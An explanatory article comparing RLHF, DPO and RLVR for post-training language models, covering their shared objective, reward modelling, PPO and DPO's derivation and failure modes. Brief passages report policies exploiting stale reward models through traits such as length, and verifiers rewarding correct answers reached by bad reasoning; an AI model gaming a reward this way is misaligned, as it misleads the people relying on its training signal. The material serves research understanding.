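# RLHF, DPO and RLVR compared: where the reward comes from, what it suits and how subjective it is

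## What RLHF, DPO and RLVR are and the two choices that separate them

RLHF, DPO and RLVR are three methods of training a language model after pretraining, the first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It trains a second model to predict those judgements, then trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same kind of judgement but skips the second model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces these judgements with an automatic check, such as whether the number at the end of a maths solution matches the known answer. Some developers apply more than one of these methods to the same model.

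### Why imitation is not enough

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pretraining adjusts it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering it. In an example from Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, a base model given a question about the capital of France may follow it with a question about the capital of Germany. Predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from doing what a user wants, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) blamed this difference for much of what was wrong with early models, such as made-up facts and ignored instructions.

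Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce, token by token, example responses written by people or stronger models. This teaches the question-and-answer format, and most training recipes include it. But good examples are expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact there is no single correct response to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) also points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that a model that only copies people has little chance of finding a better method than theirs, and the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore skipped SFT altogether in one of its models.

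Some direct evidence comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same small base model in several ways, each on 5,000 examples or prompts. The base model solved 71.6% of MATH500, a set of competition problems. The version trained with SFT on written-out maths solutions solved 65.8%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning with an answer check solved 79.8%. Five thousand examples is few for SFT (some recipes use about a million), so this is a case where imitation failed, but it doesn't show how well imitation can work.

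### The objective the three methods share

The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability π(*y*|*x*) to each possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. A rollout is one response, or one whole attempt at a task, that the policy samples during training. A chat rollout may be a few hundred tokens long, but an agent's can be much longer. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows data from a Microsoft AI training run in which software-engineering rollouts had a median length of 93 minutes. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is a number that rates the response, and training aims to raise it. Usually the whole response gets a single reward, which doesn't show which tokens contributed to it.

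The standard objective then reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training maximizes the average reward of the policy's own responses to the training prompts *D*, minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the policy's responses. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to give some response, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that response's reward by 0.23.

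The penalty exists because a learned reward is only accurate near the kind of text it was fitted to. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps responses varied and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. How much the penalty matters in practice is less clear. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Yin and colleagues set β to zero. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) does the same, following several other recent papers.

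In RLHF, the *r* in the formula is the reward model, the second model trained on people's comparisons. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) defines RLVR as keeping the same objective but replacing the reward model with a verification function. In its runs, a correct answer received a reward of 10 and anything else received 0. DPO has no separate *r*. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under a standard model of how people choose between two options, a single loss on preference pairs implicitly optimizes the same objective.

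### Source and algorithm

Two choices separate these methods. The first is whether the signal comes from people comparing responses, a model comparing them, or a verifier (usually a program) checking them. The second is which algorithm uses that signal to update the policy. PPO compares each response's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with those of the others. DPO takes a pair of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

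Much of the confusion between RLHF, DPO and RLVR comes from their names, which describe different choices. "DPO" names an algorithm, while "RLVR" names a source of reward. "RLHF" literally names a source too, but in common use it also implies the reward model and an algorithm like PPO. RLHF and DPO therefore share a source but use different algorithms. RLVR changes the source and can keep RLHF's algorithm, as when Lambert and colleagues trained their RLVR stage with PPO.

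Researchers have also tried less common combinations. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on maths problems, using a verifier to build the pairs. They paired a random correct response, as the winner, with a random incorrect one, as the loser, and skipped prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. Yin and colleagues ran PPO on maths problems with a reward model that had no access to the answers. DeepSeek used GRPO with a helpfulness reward model, which it trained on 66,000 pairs judged by another of its models.

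| Source of the signal | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, by people or by a model | Usual RLHF (Ouyang and colleagues); maths scored by a reward model (Yin and colleagues) | Helpfulness reward from model-judged pairs (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Usual DPO (Rafailov and colleagues); DPO on synthetic pairs (Lambert and colleagues) |
| Checks by a verifier | RLVR under its first use of the name (Lambert and colleagues) | RLVR in its best-known form (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Maths pairs that a verifier sorted (Lanchantin and colleagues) |

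The table's rows are less distinct than they look. One of the verifiers in Yin and colleagues' experiments is a small language model that compares answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses one kind of reward, a language model that reasons before it judges, for both maths and open-ended instructions.

One practical reason RLVR is often paired with GRPO is that GRPO doesn't have to predict the final reward from a half-finished response, as PPO's learned estimate does. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that this prediction is hard when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end of a proof or program. But the pairing is a matter of convenience. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats the common online algorithms as different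 ways of pursuing the same objective, maximizing reward.

Separating the two choices makes experiments easier to interpret. A typical RLHF model and a typical RLVR model differ in their reward, their training prompts and often their algorithm, so a difference in their scores has at least three possible causes. For this reason, Yin and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed at PPO. With the same maths prompts, training with a verifier gave 79.8% on MATH500 and training with a reward model gave 78.8%, so the source of the reward made very little difference, at least on that benchmark.

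### Offline and online training

Comparisons of RLHF with DPO often obscure one more difference, which is whether training is online or offline. Online training samples new responses from the current policy as it changes, while offline training uses responses collected beforehand. PPO and GRPO normally run online and DPO was designed to run offline, so when PPO outperforms DPO, the advantage may come from the fresh responses.

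Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that started at 47.4% on MATH500. All the training runs used a maths verifier:

- Offline DPO reached 53.7%.
- Online DPO, with new responses at every step, reached 58.7%.
- Online GRPO reached 58.1%.

DPO worked just as well (58.9%) with what the paper calls semi-online training, where the model that generates the responses is refreshed only once every 100 steps. The pattern held for chat prompts with a reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where another model (here a version of GPT-4) judges the responses, the win rate was 53.2% for offline DPO, 83.1% for online DPO and 75.2% for GRPO.

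These results come from one starting model, but other work has found similar results. According to *Humanline* (2025), earlier studies found that online DPO closes much, but not all, of the gap with PPO, and that PPO on a fixed dataset does about as well as offline DPO. Online training takes more compute and is less stable than offline training.

### Two prompts through three methods

Take a user who writes "help me word an apology" after forgetting a friend's birthday, and another who wants to know how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. (The answer is 47.)

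RLHF needs people to compare drafts of the apology. If one draft admits the mistake and another makes excuses, most people would presumably pick the first. The reward model is trained on thousands of such choices, covering all sorts of prompts. The policy then writes new apologies, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the high-scoring kind more likely. RLHF can also be used on the maths question, but the reward model isn't given the correct answer, 47, so it may give a fluent wrong solution a high score.

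DPO can use the same pair of apologies. Offline DPO doesn't sample new drafts or fit a reward model. You compute the loss from the two drafts, the label, and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give each draft. If both drafts are bad, DPO still trains the policy to favour the less bad one. For the maths question, it needs one better and one worse solution, which either a person or a verifier can label.

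The maths question is the easy case for RLVR. Training on it requires the prompt, the reference answer and a program that finds the final number in a response. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question; here, only those that end in 47 would get the reward. Because the program checks only the final number, nobody has to read the responses, but one that reaches 47 by bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

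The apology has no reference answer, so plain RLVR can check very little about it. A program could check that the message stays under 100 words or mentions the birthday, and Lambert and colleagues trained on constraints of this kind. These checks can't determine whether the message would make the friend feel better.

### A short history

RLHF began with Atari games and simulated robots. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people choose between short clips of an agent's behaviour, learned a reward from those choices and used it to train the agent. By 2019 researchers were applying the idea to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as continuing a text in a given style.

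By RLHF, most people now mean the method used to train InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps: SFT on about 13,000 prompts, a reward model trained on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and PPO on 31,000 more. The contractors preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's responses to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT used nearly the same method later that year.

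DPO followed in May 2023 but took some months to catch on. The RLHF Book attributes the delay to the learning rate, because the first strong DPO models, such as Zephyr-Beta that autumn, all depended on finding a lower one. DPO then became the usual choice for openly documented models, whose makers could rarely afford the full RLHF pipeline.

Lambert and colleagues coined the name RLVR in November 2024. They acknowledge that rewarding correct answers was an older idea, but they added it to a general training recipe, after SFT and DPO. The gains were modest. On grade-school maths problems, their 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and their 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. Two months later, DeepSeek applied GRPO with rule-based rewards directly to a base model at a much larger scale, raising its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from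 15.6% to 77.9%.

Since then, reinforcement learning has grown from a small final step to the largest part of the work. Lambert cites an estimate that has post-training rising from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, and pretraining falling from 67% to 7%. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one.

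## RLHF: from human comparisons to a learned reward

RLHF suits tasks where people can recognize a good result but can't demonstrate it or define it in a formula. For example, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Raters in their experiments took 3 to 5 seconds on average to choose between two short clips. In some domains people found this easier than giving each clip a numerical score, and the choices were just as useful for training.

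An hour of human feedback was enough only because the reward model did most of the scoring. These agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and people judged less than 1% of the agents' behavior. RLHF for language models works the same way, except that people compare written responses instead of clips.

### Collecting the comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,207 prompts. Customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT wrote 26,584 of them, and contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, a contractor rated four to nine responses from 1 to 7, flagged problems such as made-up facts, and then ranked the whole set.

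A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The full dataset therefore had roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch fixed this and saved compute, because the model had to process each response only once.

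The data also depended on the contractors' instructions, which put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training and below them for the final evaluation. Usually only one contractor ranked a given set, although two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. A single label is therefore a noisy sample of opinion, and the method that turns labels into scores has to allow for that.

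### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual method is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength *p*, and the probability that a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). Writing each strength as *p* = *e*^*r* allows the score *r* to be any number, positive or negative. For a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l*, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the chosen response's strength gives:

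$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

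$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a birthday apology that admits the mistake and 0.2 to one that makes excuses. The gap is 1, and σ(1) = 0.731, so the model predicts that 73.1% of raters will choose the first. The loss is −log(0.731) = 0.313 if a rater chooses the first and −log(0.269) = 1.313 if they choose the second.

Less likely labels also change the scores more. Choosing the first apology widens the gap in proportion to 0.269, while choosing the second narrows it in proportion to 0.731. Over many raters, these changes balance when 73.1% choose the first apology. The gap therefore measures how reliably raters agree on the better response, not how much better it is. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that divides the raters.

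The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs one number instead of a probability for every possible next token. That number is a weighted sum of the values in the network's final internal representation of the prompt and response. Liu and colleagues note that this representation has 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA 7B. If the representation stayed fixed, training would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' representations, but in practice the whole network trains. The RLHF Book recommends training for a single pass through the data.

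The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that all responses to a prompt lie on one scale. If 73.1% of raters prefer A to B and 73.1% prefer B to C, each gap in score is 1, so A scores 2 points above C and 88.1% of raters should prefer A to C. If most raters prefer C to A instead, no set of scores can fit all three preferences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that an exact fit exists only when the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A. Scores that pass this test can still be wrong, because a habitual liking for familiar formats also fits on a single scale and can outweigh what raters would decide if they paid full attention.

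Raters also sometimes click the wrong button, however obvious the answer is. The plain formula doesn't account for this, because its chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random.

### Scores for different prompts

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the two apologies scored 101.2 and 100.2, the prediction and the loss would be the same. Adding any amount *c*(*x*) to all the scores for prompt *x* also leaves every training comparison unchanged, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. So if an apology scores 1.2 and a poem written for another user scores 3, the poem isn't necessarily the better response.

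*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews the classical theory, in which comparisons determine the scores up to one shared constant if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. RLHF data has no such chain, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. They could compare responses to different prompts instead, but *Reviving The Classics* (2025) points out that this only makes sense if you assume people judge responses to every prompt on a common scale.

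In principle, the missing information does not harm policy training, because a shift changes the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount and so leaves the best policy unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a constant from the reward so that the contractors' example responses scored zero on average. This set the overall level but did not change the offsets between prompts.

The offsets do matter when developers use a reward model to pick the best examples from a dataset with many prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts with four rated responses each, keeping the top-scoring 30%. The kept responses had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. Removing the offsets, by subtracting each model's average score on other responses to the same prompt, lowered helpfulness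 for all six models by 0.07 to 0.33 points. If the offsets had been meaningless, removing them should have raised helpfulness or left it unchanged.

So raw scores carry some information across prompts, even in the three models trained on pairs, presumably because one network scores everything and reuses what it has learned. But the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to also match each prompt's average rating, the selected responses were about 0.12 points better than without that target. These models were slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt (75.3% accuracy against 76.1%), so choosing a model by the usual accuracy test would have led to worse selected responses.

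*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model without pairs, using people's follow-up messages in real chatbot conversations as absolute ratings of the previous response. About 82% of these messages contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% positive, but filtering still left 186,000 usable examples. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored below most conventional reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, but above all of them on a harder test designed to detect reward models biased by style and length. Users often complained when a model had rightly refused a request, and leaving 572 such labels uncorrected lowered a smaller version's accuracy on cases where refusal was the better response from 90.4% to 28.5%.

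### Training the policy with PPO

PPO in its usual form keeps four models in memory. Two of them learn during this stage and two stay frozen.

| Model | Starting point | Learns? | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | SFT model | Yes | Responses, and the probability of each token in them |
| Reference model | SFT model | No | The probability the starting model gives to the same tokens |
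| Reward model | Fitted to human comparisons | No | One score for the finished response |
| Value model | Usually a copy of the reward model | Yes | A running estimate of the reward still to come |

The four models needn't be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a value model of 6 billion parameters each with every policy, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that four models of 7 billion parameters each take up about 280 GB of memory. The policy and the value model use most of it because they are being trained, which requires memory for their gradients and optimizer state as well as their parameters (*HybridFlow*, 2024).

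One round of training, as *HetRL* (2025) lays it out, runs like this:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reference, reward and value models process those responses and produce their numbers.
3. The policy and the value model update.

If the policy's log-probability for the apology that scored 1.2 has risen to 10 above the reference model's, InstructGPT's β of 0.02 gives a KL penalty of 0.2 and a net reward of 1.0. If the value model predicted 0.7 for this prompt, the advantage, which is the net reward minus that prediction, is 0.3. Because the advantage is positive, PPO makes the response more likely.

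The value model also helps identify which words led to the reward. It makes a new estimate after every token, and in the simplest version a token's advantage is the change in that estimate plus any reward given at that point. If the estimate rises from 0.7 to 1.1 when the apology admits the mistake, and the net reward is 1.0 after a clumsy last line, the admission gets an advantage of +0.4 and the last line gets −0.1. This example ignores the token-by-token KL penalty. The accuracy of these advantages depends on the value model, which is trained during the same run.

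PPO then limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token *t* it maximizes

$$\min\Big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\Big)$$

where *A_t* is the advantage and ρ*_t* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. InstructGPT set ε to 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, PPO stops pushing once it passes 0.12. With a negative advantage, it stops below 0.08. Clipping limits the change from each batch, while the KL penalty limits the total drift from the reference model.

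InstructGPT's PPO stage was short by current standards. Each policy generated 256,000 responses in 500 batches of 512, or about eight responses for each of the 31,000 prompts.

The training also made the policy worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. A larger KL penalty didn't fully fix this, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, which recovered most of the lost performance. They used this mixture to train the models they call InstructGPT.

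### What the InstructGPT experiment found

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, a base model of the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was prompted with examples of following instructions.

These comparisons, like the one the 1.3-billion-parameter model won against GPT-3, measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, because GPT-3 had neither. Comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only SFT is a better test of the reward model and PPO. InstructGPT won 73.4% of those comparisons.

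A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the contractors whose taste had shaped the model. The results also didn't change much on prompts that customers had originally written for GPT-3.

Some of InstructGPT's gains didn't depend on taste. On tasks such as summarization, where the response should only use information in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it was no less biased on two tests of social stereotypes, and it had started to hedge. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many factors to predict the outcome accurately. The researchers suspect this was because they had told contractors to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty. The contractors may have favoured hedged answers, and the policy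 would then have learned that preference through the reward model.

### When a model labels the pairs

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, rather than a person, compares the responses. The rest of the process can stay the same. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model this way.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods at Google. They gave the labelling model, PaLM 2 Large, a set of instructions, a text and two candidate responses, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the candidates affected the result, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

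This produces a soft label, such as 60% for the first response and 40% for the second, whereas a human rater picks one response. The loss weights the two outcomes by these percentages. For the apologies, with their gap of 1, the loss would be 0.6 × 0.313 + 0.4 × 1.313 = 0.713, and training would shrink the gap towards 0.41, where the predicted probability is 60%.

Human evaluators then compared the trained policies, which were much smaller PaLM 2 models. (Lee and colleagues used a simpler algorithm than PPO for both.)

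| Task and measure | SFT only | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization: win rate against SFT | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against SFT | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, the RLAIF and RLHF summaries each won half the time. Training on AI and human labels together was no better than training on human labels alone.

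In RLAIF, the labelling model and its instructions determine what counts as better. A developer can change the standard by rewriting the instructions and labelling everything again, without retraining contractors. Human preferences still influenced the result indirectly in the work by Lee and colleagues, who chose the instructions for each task by checking which version agreed best with existing human labels. More detailed instructions improved that agreement only on some tasks.

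The labelling model doesn't have to be larger than the policy. When the two were the same size, RLAIF summaries still beat SFT summaries 68% of the time. Another version dropped the reward model and had the labelling model rate each new response from 1 to 10 during training. Its summaries beat SFT summaries 74% of the time, and beat those from the same-size version with a reward model 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the same model served as both the labeller and the starting point for training, and the trained policy beat it in 66% of comparisons.

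### Scoring any response to any prompt

A reward model needs only the prompt and the response to produce a score, whereas a verifier also needs something to check against, which someone has to supply for each kind of task. InstructGPT's reward model scored all 256,000 responses in PPO training, although none of the 31,000 prompts came with a human label or a correct answer. Its scores also vary by degree, so they can distinguish between two acceptable apologies that would both pass a simple check.

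Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering, which are the easiest to score automatically, made up about 18%. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks, most of them chosen because they are easy to score automatically. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models learned by imitation, so the comparison doesn't test RLHF against RLVR, but it does suggest that easily scored tasks leave out much of ordinary use.

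Most of a reward model's training comparisons come from an early version of the policy, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model stale. The policy may then learn to produce responses that score well for bad reasons, such as their length. The KL penalty slows this down, and developers can collect new comparisons on the latest policy and retrain the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues collected some comparisons this way, but most of theirs still came from models trained only with SFT.

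## DPO: training on comparisons without a separate reward model

In RLHF the comparisons train only the reward model, and the policy then learns from that model's scores. Direct preference optimization trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy's probabilities define a reward, so fitting that reward to the comparisons trains the policy and replaces both stages of RLHF. The derivation needs only the shared objective and the Bradley–Terry model.

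### From the shared objective to a loss on pairs

Take a single prompt *x*. The objective is to maximize the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the policy's responses. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

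The denominator is a positive number for every response, but these numbers don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each of them by their sum, *Z*(*x*), gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). The policy doesn't affect *Z*(*x*), and a KL divergence is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π\*.

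The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by *e*^(*r*/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. A smaller β gives the rewards more influence. The two birthday apologies in the RLHF example had rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, a gap of 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better apology over the worse one by 2.7, and with β = 0.1, by about 22,000.

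This formula is older than DPO, but it's hard to use directly because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses that are 100 tokens long. Rafailov and colleagues instead used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

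The Bradley–Terry model only uses the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain β log *Z*(*x*), so the term nobody can compute cancels. What remains is the probability of a rater's choice, written entirely in terms of two language models. The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of the unknown π\* and fit it in the same way as a reward model, by minimizing the negative log-probability of the raters' choices:

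$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *r̂*(*x*, *y*) stands for β log(π_θ(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)), the policy's implicit reward for a response. It plays the part of the reward model's score.

The term that cancelled is a per-prompt offset, which comparisons can't determine in RLHF either. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, you can turn any reward function into an implicit reward by adding the right offset for each prompt. DPO therefore doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent.

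The algebra is exact, but it describes the case where the comparisons determine the reward of every response. Real datasets often have only two responses per prompt, and many policies fit that comparison equally well, which causes most of DPO's known problems.

### What one update does

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

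Suppose β is 0.1 and some training has raised the log-probability of the honest apology by 2 and lowered that of the excuse-making one by 3. The margin between the implicit rewards is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) = 0.622, the loss is −log(0.622) = 0.474. The policy, read as a reward model, now predicts that about 62% of raters would choose the honest apology.

The policy has changed a lot to make this modest prediction. It is now 7.4 times as likely as before to write the honest apology and one-twentieth as likely to write the other one. For the policy to predict 73.1%, as the reward model did, the two log-probabilities would have to move apart by 10.

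The gradient of the loss shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracketed term raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The σ term in front weights each pair by the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair and is 0.378 in the example above. If the implicit reward were higher for the rejected response by 2, the weight would be 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they tried a simpler method without this weight.

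### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Suppose the log-probability falls by 3 for the honest apology and by 10 for the excuse-making one. The margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 10) = 0.7 and the loss is 0.403, which is lower than in the first example. But the policy is now 20 times less likely to write the good apology. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which no rater has compared.

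Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

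This happens because of how the model represents words. Each token has a vector, and the model makes a token likely when its internal state points in a similar direction. DPO moves that state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, negation, with "No" at 3, "Never" at 4 and "Yes" at −3. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is 3 − 4 = −1, so the state moves towards less negation. The scores then change in proportion to 3 × −1 = −3 for "No", −4 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". The loss depends only on the gap between "No" and "Never", so it falls even though "Yes" has gained on both.

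For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. To compute it, they sum the states over each response's tokens, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They then trained three models on groups of 512 pairs, where the groups had different scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses' log-probability fell, and in the groups with the lowest scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the effect.

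This can matter a lot in safety training. Razin and colleagues had chat models write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, and used a judge model to mark refusals as better. The models already refused so often that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on its training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though the training was meant only to teach refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the chosen response also prevented it, but increased refusals less.

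Displacement is probably benign in most general chat training, since DPO improves models there. Surprisingly, the reference model doesn't prevent the catastrophic kind. In the shared objective, the KL penalty is averaged over the policy's own responses, so it covers anything the policy starts to write more often. But in the DPO loss, the reference model appears only in the terms for the two responses in the pair.

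*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third 0, and the only comparison says that the first is better than the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 also minimizes it. PPO can't arrive at that policy, because the KL penalty for the third response would be infinite. Real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero, so this is a limiting case, but it shows how DPO can move probability to responses that appear in no comparison.

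### DPO against PPO

DPO did better than PPO in the first comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues used each method to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the PPO model's. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. DPO also needed almost no tuning.

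PPO needs tuning, and a badly tuned PPO run can make DPO look better than it is. When Xu and colleagues first ran PPO on APPS, a set of programming problems, the share of introductory problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts fell from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%.

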